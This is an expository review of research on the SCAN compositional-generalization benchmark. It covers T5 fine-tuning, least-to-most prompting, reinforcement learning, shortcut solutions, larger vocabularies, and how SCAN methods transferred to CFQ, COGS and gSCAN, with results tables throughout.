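The special-purpose systems came with a procedure for breaking commands into parts. A pretrained language model has nothing built in for SCAN, but it has learned from a huge amount of text in which words like "twice" and "left" are common. Whether this helped on the length split depended on how researchers used the model. Models trained further on short SCAN commands scored below 25%. One model scored 99.7% when its prompt showed how to break a command into parts.

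### Fine-tuning T5

T5 is a Transformer that Google pretrained by having it fill in missing pieces of text. It comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned every size on SCAN, continuing the training with SCAN commands and answers. For comparison, they also trained the smallest T5 on SCAN from scratch. The table gives the percentage of test commands answered correctly, and its last column is an average over the three MCD splits.

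| T5 version | "Jump" | "Turn left" | "Around right" | "Opposite right" | "Right" | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, not pretrained | 1.4 | 45.7 | 5.3 | 30.5 | 44.6 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| small | 84.1 | 73.0 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 88.7 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| base | 99.5 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 99.2 | 73.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| large | 98.3 | 69.2 | 46.8 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| 3 billion | 99.0 | 65.1 | 27.4 | 90.0 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
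| 11 billion | 98.3 | 87.9 | 49.2 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 2.0 | 9.1 |

Pretraining almost solved the "jump" split but lowered the score on the length split. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because those networks differ only in pretraining. The effect of model size is less certain, because accuracy on the length split rose from the small model to the base model before it fell, and Furrer and colleagues ran the three largest models only once on the hand-made splits.

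They hypothesise that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute one word or phrase for a similar one, because it gives similar words similar internal representations. The "jump" test requires this kind of substitution. Unlike Lake and Baroni's LSTM, a pretrained model starts with a representation of "jump" that is close to those of "walk" and "run". Substitution is less useful for "around right", where the model has to build a phrase it has never seen with any verb.

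The hypothesis explains why pretraining did not help with length, but not why it made the scores worse. Furrer and colleagues leave open whether pretraining actively harms a model's ability to build larger structures from known parts. They found a related limit on the MCD splits of CFQ, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, where pretraining improved accuracy only for lengths that had occurred in training.

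The missing construction ("walk around left thrice" and its variants) cannot explain the 2.0%. That score is about 78 correct answers, but 776 of the test commands do not contain the construction. The largest T5 therefore failed on at least 698 commands that only join two familiar clauses. Overfitting may have contributed, because Furrer and colleagues chose the number of training steps using the random split, which does not reveal when a model starts to fit short answers too closely.

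### Least-to-most prompting

Researchers can also use a language model without further training. They write a prompt containing a few examples and then a new problem, and the model continues the text. In standard prompting, each example is a problem with its answer, and chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added an earlier stage in which the model breaks the problem into smaller ones. The model then solves these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

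One test command was "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", which requires 27 actions. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 for writing program code.

1. The first prompt contains examples of commands broken into parts. The model continues it with a list for the new command: "jump left", "jump around left", "jump around left thrice", "walk opposite right".
2. The second prompt contains examples of commands with their actions and an explanation. The model solves the four parts one at a time, and then the whole command.
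3. The model writes its answers in a shorthand borrowed from the programming language Python, where `* 4` means "four times over". A script expands the last answer into 27 actions.

```
jump left                  "TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"
jump around left           ("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4
jump around left thrice    ("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3
walk opposite right        "TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"
whole command              ("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3
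                             + "TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"
```

Each step is small. For example, when the model gets to "thrice", the prompt already contains the actions for "jump around left", so the model only has to append `* 3`.

Zhou and colleagues tried three models on the length split. They tested text-davinci-002 on only 100 of the commands.

| Kind of prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
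|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same explained examples as the second prompt above, so the whole gain from 16.2% to 99.7% came from the extra stage. Zhou and colleagues print five commands on which chain-of-thought prompting failed, and all five contain the missing construction. In four of them the model applied only one of the two repetitions. For "walk around left thrice", for example, it wrote LTURN WALK four times instead of twelve. These five selected examples are weak evidence that the construction caused the failures, since four fifths of the test commands contain it and the model got some of them right.

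With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 made 13 errors on the 3,920 test commands. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", so both clauses were right but in the wrong order. In the other six, it miscounted when "twice" or "thrice" followed "around". It repeated RTURN RUN nine times for "run around right thrice", and RTURN JUMP eight times for "jump around right thrice". It never broke a command into the wrong parts. The older code-davinci-001 did so in 7 of the 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, so the weaker model had trouble following the demonstrated procedure.

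### What the prompt supplied

The two prompts contain 22 examples. Zhou and colleagues' headline figure of 14 includes only the examples with answers. The table lists all 22 by the number of actions each one needs.

| Actions | Shown with the answer | Shown only broken into parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left; turn right | |
| 2 | jump left; run right; look twice; walk after run; turn opposite left; turn opposite right | |
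| 3 | run and look twice; walk opposite left | run opposite right |
| 4 | turn around left; turn around right | look right after look twice |
| 6 | jump right thrice | run left twice and run right |
| 7 | | turn right after run right thrice |
| 8 | walk around left | jump around right |
| 10 | | jump opposite right thrice and walk; look opposite right thrice after walk |
| 25 | | look around right thrice and walk |

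This test was harder than the standard one in one respect, because the longest answer in the prompt has 8 actions, compared with 22 in the standard training set. But the last row contains a command from the test set. The prompt does not include the actions for that command, so no answer leaked, though it does list the command's parts in order: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice". This order shows that "around" applies before "thrice", the one fact that the standard training commands do not establish.

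Zhou and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of this example from the effect of working in small steps, because the extra stage introduced both at once.

Zhou and colleagues also chose the other examples, 14 answered commands, to "fully cover the semantics" of SCAN, and all 13 SCAN words appear in them. The explanations give the rules almost outright. For example, the explanation for "jump right thrice" gives the answer as the output of "jump right" repeated three times. A network trained on the standard split has to learn such a rule without an explanation.

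The shorthand removes most of the difference in length. An answer of 48 actions, the longest in SCAN, takes four action names and four numbers. So does the 18-action answer to "walk opposite left thrice and run opposite right thrice", which is short enough for the standard training set:

```
48 actions:  ("TURN_LEFT" + "WALK") * 4 * 3 + ("TURN_RIGHT" + "RUN") * 4 * 3
18 actions:  ("TURN_LEFT" * 2 + "WALK") * 3 + ("TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "RUN") * 3
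```

A model that writes in this notation never has to produce a long run of actions and stop at the right one. The notation was not enough by itself, because the standard and chain-of-thought prompts also used it and scored below 17%.

The script was not essential either. Zhou and colleagues wrote another prompt, with six examples, that had code-davinci-002 expand the shorthand itself. The model got 99.7% of 1,000 expressions right, although the longest example had only 18 actions. The prompt also had the model number the repetitions as it wrote them, so it did not have to keep count internally, as a network otherwise must when writing LTURN WALK twelve times in a row.

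Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a task without shorthand, joining the last letters of a list of words. The examples used lists of two or three words. Accuracy fell from 94.0% on lists of four words to 74.0% on lists of twelve, mostly because the model dropped or added a letter while extending its previous answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, it fell much further, from 84.2% to 31.8%, so working in small steps reduced the effect of length but did not remove it.

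Lake and Baroni designed their test to find out whether a learner that has seen only short commands will find the rules. This experiment no longer tests that, because people who knew the rules chose examples of each one and demonstrated the procedure. The 16,990 training commands were not used, and the split only determined which commands the model had to answer. Zhou and colleagues got the same accuracy on the other splits and on the whole of SCAN, as one would expect if the split made no difference.

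The 99.7% is still impressive, because a general-purpose model followed a procedure of several steps on thousands of commands with almost no errors, without being trained to do so. The systems in the previous section needed special machinery for this. The program-synthesis system needed only about 150 training examples, though, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that specialised systems train on more than 15,000.

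### Reinforcement learning on the length split

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested whether newer language models could learn the rules from the short commands alone. It used two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers first fine-tuned each model in the usual way, by raising the probability of every correct next token. They suspected that this teaches a model to imitate common fragments of answers, so they continued with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer only as a whole.

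For each training command, the model writes eight answers, and each answer i gets a reward r<sub>i</sub>. The method then compares the answers with each other:

advantage of answer i = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The researchers tried two rewards. The simple one is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The composite one gives partial credit:

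0.1 × (share of the required kinds of action that appear) + 0.2 × (share of positions where the pattern is right).

The pattern is the answer with its actions replaced by variables, so JUMP JUMP LTURN becomes x x y. The table gives accuracy on the length split, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 11.88% | 18.41% |
| with the simple reward | 18.49% | 22.68% |
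| with the composite reward | 23.44% | 21.81% |

Reinforcement learning helped both models, but the best result is only a few points above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's small GRU scored. Both language models have billions of parameters and were trained on far more text than any network from 2018.

The gain also seems to have come from choosing better among answers the models could already produce. The researchers let the models try each command several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

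| Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 11.02% | 20.69% | 23.77% |
| with the simple reward | 18.57% | 21.10% | 23.81% |
| with the composite reward | 23.85% | 24.21% | 24.39% |

With ten attempts, all three versions solved about 24% of the commands. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give the right answer on its first attempt, but barely increased the number of commands it could solve within ten. It could do little more because the rewards came from training commands, none of which is long or contains the missing construction.

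Many of the wrong answers were near misses. Llama with the composite reward got only 23.44% of its answers fully correct, but on average its answers matched the correct ones at 92.41% of positions, so its wrong answers must have matched at about 90%. This measure can overstate how close an answer was, because it ignores any extra actions after the point where the answer should have ended.

The researchers also plotted accuracy for four ranges of output length: 24–26, 27–30, 31–35, and 36 or more actions. For every kind of training, accuracy generally declined beyond the first range. Reinforcement learning had its largest advantage within that range. They conclude that models generalise less well as outputs get longer. But the ranges also differ in how many commands contain the missing construction, as a count from the grammar shows:

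| Actions needed | Test commands | Without the construction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 | 1,296 | 584 | 45.1% |
| 27–30 | 1,472 | 64 | 4.3% |
| 31–35 | 704 | 128 | 18.2% |
| 36 or more | 448 | 0 | 0% |

A model that could join familiar clauses at any length but always failed on the construction would score the percentages in the last column. Its accuracy would drop sharply after 26 actions even though length was not the cause, so the decline is not clear evidence of a problem with length. The construction is not the full explanation either, since 23.44% is about 919 correct answers and at least 143 of those must contain it.

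### Prompts without special help

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave sixteen language models 1,000 SCAN commands with a much plainer prompt. It contained five to eight example commands with their actions, but no demonstration of how to break a command into parts. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows seven of the sixteen.

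| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.10% | 87.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.85% | 81.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 88.05% | 88.55% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.42% | 81.70% |
| GPT-4o | 82.90% | 82.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.32% | 33.53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.92% | 23.79% |
| average of all sixteen | 62.79% | 60.04% |

Larger models did much better here, whereas the largest versions of T5 did worst on the length split after fine-tuning. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) describes the same contrast in a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, which used other tests. Increasing model size helped fine-tuned models little and sometimes made them worse, but it improved prompted models. Even large prompted models, however, scored below much smaller fine-tuned ones.

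Asking for reasoning lowered the average slightly. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect on eight other tasks. They attribute it partly to models stating the wrong rule and partly to the reasoning text separating the examples from the answer. Their prompts asked for reasoning without demonstrating it, so the result does not contradict the success of least-to-most prompting.

None of these figures is a score on the length split, because Zheng and colleagues do not state which part of SCAN their commands came from. If they drew the commands at random from the whole dataset, about 187 of the 1,000 needed 24 actions or more. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 69 errors, so it would have got at least 118 of those long commands right, or 63%. That would be far above the score of any fine-tuned model in this section, and Gemini was given fewer than ten examples and no shorthand.

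Familiar words may have helped the models on SCAN, because they had already learned what a word like "twice" means in English. The same models also attempted MiniSCAN, a task with made-up words whose rules they had to infer from 14 examples. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.50% on it and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.80%. MiniSCAN also has different rules, so the gap between the SCAN and MiniSCAN scores doesn't cleanly measure the effect of familiar words. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN itself may also have been in the pretraining data.

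Length-split scores for 2026 models with plain prompts are hard to find. Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen models on SCAN, all from early 2025 or before, and left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because these cannot answer directly. Newer models are much more capable, so 93.1% is better read as a lower bound on what plain prompting can achieve than as an estimate for current models.

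## Can a model score well on SCAN without composing meanings?

At least on the random split, a model can get every test command right without composing meanings. It can translate each command piece by piece, using memorised answers for the pieces. In 2018, Bastings and colleagues concluded more generally that a good SCAN score does not necessarily mean that a model can generalise in the way the benchmark was built to test. One of them, Marco Baroni, had helped to introduce SCAN a few months earlier.

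### Translating with a pointer

In ordinary writing, the next word depends heavily on the words before it. In SCAN, the command alone determines every action. A model can keep a pointer to its place in the command, plus a count of repetitions, and ignore everything it has already written. Take "jump opposite left after walk twice":

1. "After" means that the second clause comes first, so the pointer starts at "walk".
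2. "Walk" translates to WALK and "twice" sets the count to two, so the model writes WALK WALK.
3. The pointer moves back to the start of the command. "Jump opposite left" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. The pointer has covered both clauses, so the model stops.

Counting is enough for SCAN because its commands have few levels of nesting. "Twice" and "thrice" apply to a single phrase, and "after" occurs at most once.

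An even cruder method also works on the random split. Suppose a program memorises the answer to every clause that occurs in training, such as "walk around left twice", without any notion of what "around" or "twice" means. It then joins two memorised answers in the order that "and" or "after" requires. The grammar determines how it would score:

| Split | Clauses it can memorise | Test commands right |
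|---|---|---|
| random | 102 of 102 | 100% |
| "turn left" | 100 of 102 | 32.9% |
| length | 94 of 102 | 19.8% |
| "jump" | 82 of 102 | 4.2% |
| "around right" | 87 of 99 | 0% |

So a perfect score on the random split requires almost no composition. The other splits are less vulnerable to this shortcut. On the length split, the shortcut scores exactly 19.8%, the same score at which several networks plateaued.

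### Cutting the link to earlier outputs

Bastings and colleagues tested their argument by cutting the connection that gives the decoder its previous action as input. The network's hidden state still changed from step to step, so it could keep count, but it had no information about which actions it had chosen. In symbols, the probability of the t-th action changes from

p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>) to p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, t),

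where x is the command. If SCAN answers depended on earlier actions, this should have hurt. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for networks with attention.

| Network | Link to previous action | Random | "Turn left" | "Jump" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple recurrent | intact | 100% | 81.1% | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| simple recurrent | cut | 100% | 92.0% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| GRU | intact | 100% | 59.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
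| GRU | cut | 100% | 90.8% | 0.7% | 17.8% |
| LSTM | intact | 100% | 83.8% | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| LSTM | cut | 100% | 57.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

All three networks still scored 100% on the random split, and the GRU improved from 59.1% to 90.8% on "turn left". Bastings and colleagues had predicted that weaker decoders would do better on SCAN, because a decoder that tracks its own output can learn accidental patterns in the training answers.

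The "turn left" split has such a pattern. Except in the answer to "turn left", an odd number of left turns in a row is always followed by a walk, look, run or jump. A network that has learned this will fail on "jump right and turn left", whose answer ends in a single left turn. It will correctly answer "jump right and turn left twice", because "turn opposite left" also produces two left turns. Lake and Baroni's LSTM made mistakes of this kind.

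The prediction did not hold in every case. The LSTM got much worse on "turn left" after the cut, and both it and the GRU lost nearly all of their small success on "jump". The "turn left" scores of the intact GRU and LSTM also varied widely between runs.

The cut also doesn't prove that a network isn't composing. A system that applied SCAN's rules perfectly would not need to use its earlier output either, since each command has only one answer. Comparing columns is more informative, because the same GRU design scored 100% on the random split and 0.7% on "jump", so its perfect score cannot have required general rules for combining words.

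None of these networks solved the length split, where the best score was 18.1%. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, overstate the result when they say Bastings and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf network could fully master SCAN. That is true only of the random split. The critique limits what a high SCAN score can prove, but does not show that generalising to longer answers was easy.

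### Reversing the task

Bastings and colleagues reversed every SCAN pair to make earlier outputs matter. In the new task, called NACS, the network reads the actions and writes a command. Many action sequences have several correct commands, so any command that would produce the given actions counts as correct.

For example, JUMP WALK can be "jump and walk" or "walk after jump". The second word has to be "and" if the first was "jump", and "after" if it was "walk", so a network without access to the first word it wrote has no basis for choosing the second. If its training data contained both commands, it has learned that each first word is right half of the time, and so is each second word. If it chooses them separately, it can easily produce "jump after walk", which means WALK JUMP.

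An action sequence can have many more correct commands. For example, four left turns in a row are the answer to 14 different SCAN commands, including "turn around left" and "turn opposite left twice".

On NACS, cutting the link lowered the GRU's accuracy from 99.8% to 51.2% on the random split, from 55.9% to 16.9% on "turn left" and from 17.2% to 2.0% on length. These drops support the claim that SCAN lacks a kind of dependency that NACS has.

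NACS was also harder for the intact networks in some respects. With 32 longer "jump" commands added to the training set, the intact GRU reached 99.6% on SCAN's "jump" test but 42.0% on the NACS version. The length split was about equally hard in both directions, even though on NACS the long sequence is the input and every input has a correct output of at most nine words.

Bastings and colleagues consider NACS closer to realistic tasks such as translation. Their translation experiment modestly supports this view. Cutting the link lowered the GRU's BLEU score from 32.1 to 30.2 for English-to-French translation and from 37.5 to 35.9 for French-to-English. BLEU gives credit for partial matches, so these drops aren't comparable with the ones on NACS.

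### What else SCAN leaves out

Memorising clauses is possible because SCAN has no recursion. Valvoda and colleagues point out that a finite-state transducer can in principle handle any finite set of input-output pairs. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can handle "after" in SCAN by having a different state for each possible first clause. This would not work if clauses could contain other clauses without limit, because no fixed number of states would be enough.

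*Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* uses an extended version of SCAN with no limit on the number of "and"s and "after"s. It trains Transformers on examples up to a certain length and tests them on examples up to twice as long. They got only around 15% right when the training limit was 62 tokens, but over 80% when it was 250. The relative jump in length was the same, so a single score on a single length split is weak evidence of how well a network extrapolates in general.

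SCAN also has no ambiguity. In English, "walk and jump twice" could mean walking once and jumping twice, or doing both twice. A model trained on SCAN never has to choose between two readings, so its score is no evidence that it could.

Third, SCAN leaves out context. "Jump left" has the same answer whatever is around the person who hears it. *Think before you act* (2020) gives adjectives as an example of words that do depend on context, since which square counts as "big" depends on the other objects present. A later benchmark, gSCAN, therefore pairs each command with a small grid of objects. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced gSCAN, notes that one earlier model passed some SCAN tests because its designers had built in the assumption that the four verbs are interchangeable. That assumption is less useful in gSCAN, where swapping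 one word for another can change which object the command refers to.

### A vocabulary of four verbs

SCAN's tiny vocabulary can also make a network look worse than it is. In training on the "jump" split, a network sees only three verbs in longer commands. It could learn that "twice" works with any verb, or only with "walk", "look" and "run", and three examples are not much evidence for the general rule.

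Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added made-up verbs that follow the same rules as "walk". They kept the training set no larger than the original, still showed "jump" only as a one-word command, and left the test set unchanged. With enough of these verbs, ordinary Transformers got nearly all of the test commands right. About 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number, could be enough.

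The result also held for verbs other than "jump". Patel and colleagues trained Transformers with 100 ordinary verbs and ten that appeared in training only as one-word commands, then tested them on 77,060 longer commands containing any of those ten. The best model got 94.5% right.

*Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* gives exact scores for a similar experiment, in which the training set grew along with the vocabulary:

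| Training set | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| 2 times | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| 20 times | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 200 times | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The size of the training set was not the main cause. On "around right", a model trained on a set with the vocabulary of the third row but only the size of the second scored 96.1%.

Both groups of researchers looked at how the networks represented the verbs and found that with a larger vocabulary, the representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. This fits Lake and Baroni's diagnosis of why their LSTM failed, since they had found its representation of "jump" far from the others.

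However, Patel and colleagues' networks struggled when most of the added verbs appeared in only one longer command each, so variety helps only if the network also gets enough practice with the added verbs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a Transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original "jump" training set. The Transformer did very poorly on the test when the second stage could change the whole network, but it was nearly perfect when that stage could change only the representations of individual words and actions. It had learned usable rules from the 50 verbs, and unrestricted further training on three verbs destroyed them.

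Adding more verbs would probably not solve the length split, which requires a new combination of "around" and "thrice". Adding 100 made-up directions did not help Auersperger and Pecina's network combine "around" with "twice". Moisio and colleagues instead added new kinds of phrase. For example, their made-up word "avaa" means "turn, act, turn, turn", so "walk avaa left" is LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The training set contained "opposite" in only one short command, "walk opposite right", and the test used it in longer ones. Transformers got about 0–3% right when the training set had few other kinds of phrase, and between 60% and 90% when it had dozens.

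This suggests that a more varied training set might also help with "around … thrice". But Moisio and colleagues replaced "twice" and "thrice" with other constructions and kept the average length of answers roughly constant, so they did not test this possibility.

### Mining chunks from the commands

Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, raised scores without changing the network or adding training examples. Their program searches the training commands for recurring chunks of up to four words and replaces some words with slots. It favours chunks whose answers stay about the same length when the words in the slots change. For example, "_ around _ twice" is a good chunk, but "look _ left" is a bad one because "look around left" needs eight actions and "look opposite left" needs only three.

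The program then rewrites the data with numbered slots in place of the words. "Jump twice" can become "W_1 twice", the same input the network was trained on for "walk twice". The network produces its output in terms of W_1, and the program then replaces W_1 with JUMP, using a small dictionary taken from one-word commands.

With this method, a standard Transformer scored 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". The "jump" score is a large gain for such a network, but much of the gain comes from the program, which removes the unfamiliar word before the input reaches the network. The "around right" score is no better than the 19.9% that an ordinary Transformer scored in the table above. Katrapati and Shrivastava trace some errors to chunks that treat "turn around right" and "walk around right" alike, although the two commands have answers with different patterns. They did not test the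 length split.

The study shows how substitution alone can raise a score on "jump". A system can put a new verb into a known template by identifying which words are interchangeable, without computing how "around" and "twice" combine.

### Why failing can be more informative than passing

Lake and Baroni chose a simple task so they could control exactly how the test commands differed from the training commands. This is much harder with natural language. Moisio and colleagues explain that a network that fails on real sentences may have trouble with idioms, irregular verbs or words with several meanings, rather than with composition. SCAN has none of these complications, so they can't explain a failure.

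*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) had earlier defended toy tasks as prerequisites. It introduced simple reading tests that any system capable of conversation should pass, to help researchers find out what their systems lacked. A system that fails such a test is not ready for the harder task, but passing does not rule out other weaknesses.

The same reasoning applies to SCAN. If every system that composes meanings would pass a test, then a system that fails it does not compose meanings, at least not reliably. A pass does not support the conclusion that a system composes meanings, because there may be other ways to pass, such as memorising clauses.

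The argument about failure depends on its first premise, and the results with larger vocabularies show how that premise can be wrong. The same kind of Transformer fails the "jump" test after training on three verbs and passes after training on many. The failure is good evidence that the network trained on three verbs did not learn a general rule, but not that Transformers cannot learn one. Patel and colleagues therefore think that SCAN led researchers to underestimate standard networks. A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to composition, as the Transformers did when they wrote the right actions but stopped too early.

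A model that solves one toy task can fail a very similar one. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) studied Transformer variants that had solved a task requiring them to apply chains of known functions, including chains longer than those in training. They then divided the functions into groups and tested the variants on combinations of groups that had never occurred in training. The variants failed this new test.

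## Did methods that solved SCAN work on other tasks?

Mostly they did not. Methods designed around one weakness that SCAN exposed, such as trouble with a new verb, gave little help on datasets with richer language. Pretraining, some changes to general-purpose networks and one parser that learns a grammar did help on several datasets. Researchers have made these comparisons on six main datasets:

| Dataset | Input | Output | Who wrote the inputs |
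|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ | a question, such as "Who directed Elysium?" | a query for Freebase, a large database of general facts | a program |
| COGS | a sentence, such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" | a logical form stating who did what to what | a program |
| PCFG SET | operations on strings, such as "repeat A B C" | the resulting string, here A B C A B C | a program |
| gSCAN | a command, such as "push the small red square", and a grid of objects | the actions that carry it out in that grid | a program |
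| GeoQuery | a question, such as "What states border Texas?" | a query for a database of US geography | people |
| Spider | a question about one of many databases, for example of flights | a query in SQL, the usual database language | people |

### A network designed for SCAN on database questions

Furrer and colleagues took CGPS, a network that other researchers had designed with SCAN in mind, and trained it on CFQ. CGPS gives every word two encodings. One depends on the word alone and determines what the network writes, while the other depends on the surrounding words and determines where in the command the network looks. Because the encodings are separate, what the network learns about the place of "walk" in "walk twice" also applies to "jump".

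CGPS assumes that every output token comes from an input word. The database queries in CFQ contain tokens such as SELECT that match no word in the question, so Furrer and colleagues put placeholder tokens in front of each question and retuned the settings. The table compares CGPS with three general-purpose networks. Its last two columns are averages over MCD splits, which test unfamiliar combinations of rules.

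| Network | "Jump" | "Turn left" | "Around right" | "Opposite right" | "Right" | Length | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 99.6 | 53.3 | 3.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.6 | 100.0 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 99.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 99.7 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 99.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

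CGPS scored 98.8% on SCAN's "jump" split but 2.0% on its MCD splits, so its advantage disappeared even within SCAN. On CFQ it scored less than half of what the LSTM did. It was even further behind on milder splits, where the combinations differed only moderately, so the difficulty of the MCD splits does not explain the gap. Furrer and colleagues conclude that the design can hurt performance when the combinations of rules change.

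However, CGPS had solved the "jump" split but not the length split. LANE and the program-synthesis system had both reached 100% on the length split, but Furrer and colleagues did not run either of them and expected that both would need substantial changes to work on CFQ at all.

The table also shows how much a ranking depends on the split. Judged by a single column, any of the three general-purpose networks could look like the best choice. The LSTM, for example, is the best of the three on "opposite right" and on SCAN's MCD splits, but the worst on "around right" and on CFQ's MCD splits.

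Some of these scores varied by more than 10 points between runs, and scores also depend on the choice of settings. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, report 97.6% on "around right" for an ordinary Transformer, compared with 53.3% in the table. They tried many settings and reported the ones that did best on the test commands.

### Commands in a grid

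Each gSCAN command comes with a grid that contains an agent and several objects of different colours, shapes and sizes, and the correct actions depend on where they are. Some commands also specify how the agent should move, such as "cautiously", which requires it to look left and right before it crosses each grid line. Objects of the two largest sizes are heavy, so moving one of them one cell takes two pushes.

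*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* tested an ordinary network, with an LSTM for the command and a convolutional network for the grid. It also tested the same network trained with GECA, a data-augmentation method that had scored 87% on SCAN's "jump" split and 82% on "around right". GECA generates new training examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts. Given "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it adds "the wug danced".

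Two later systems attempted the same splits. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) built a small network for each word and connected them according to a parse of the command. The word networks pass each other only maps of where to look in the grid, so the network for "small" can narrow down the circles found by the network for "circle". *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used a general-purpose Transformer with attention in both directions between the command and the grid, a common design for systems that combine text and images.

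| What is new in the test | Ordinary network | With GECA | Kuo and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random split) | 97.69 | 87.60 | 96.73 | 99.95 |
| calling a yellow square "yellow" | 54.96 | 34.92 | 94.91 | 99.90 |
| a red square as the target | 23.51 | 78.77 | 67.72 | 99.25 |
| a target to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.52 | 0.00 |
| calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.02 | 33.19 | 76.83 | 99.02 |
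| pushing a heavy square seen only being pulled | 92.52 | 85.99 | 98.67 | 99.98 |
| "cautiously", after one example | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| "pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.70 | 11.83 | 20.98 | 22.16 |

On gSCAN, GECA helped only when the target was a red square. Swapping fragments of commands about red circles and yellow squares produces commands about red squares, which the training set for that test lacks. On the random split, GECA lowered the score by 10 points because many gSCAN words occur in similar contexts but are not interchangeable.

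The gSCAN researchers concluded that the new methods for SCAN "largely exploit artifacts in SCAN". They had tested only one of those methods, so the conclusion was partly a prediction based on the design of the others.

The best system in the table, Qiu and colleagues' Transformer, was not designed for compositional generalisation. It scored at least 99% on the random split and on four of the seven others. Kuo and colleagues' network depended heavily on its parser. Their best version used a parser based on the grammar that had generated the gSCAN commands, and it scored 76.83% on "small" circles. When they used off-the-shelf English parsers instead, the score fell to 52.96% with one and 28.34% with another.

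Qiu and colleagues' Transformer failed where the test required a new sequence of actions. On the two splits with adverbs, it usually brought the agent to the right cell (97.9% and 88.2% of the time) but in the wrong manner. Qiu and colleagues think these errors have the same cause as errors on SCAN and little to do with the grid. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) describes another Transformer that failed on the same three splits.

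### Longer action sequences in the grid

gSCAN also has a length split, and it isolates length better than SCAN's does. Training answers have up to 15 actions and test answers have 16 to 47, but every command in the test also occurs in training, in grids where it takes fewer actions. No construction is missing. The table gives accuracy by the number of actions required.

| Actions needed | Ordinary network | Kuo and colleagues |
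|---|---|---|
| up to 15, as in training | 94.98% | 92.06% |
| 16 | 19.32% | 89.05% |
| 17 | 1.71% | 85.08% |
| 18 or more | below 1% | 53.67% |

The ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 95% to 19% as soon as the answers were one action longer than any in training. Length can therefore be a severe obstacle even when the commands are familiar.

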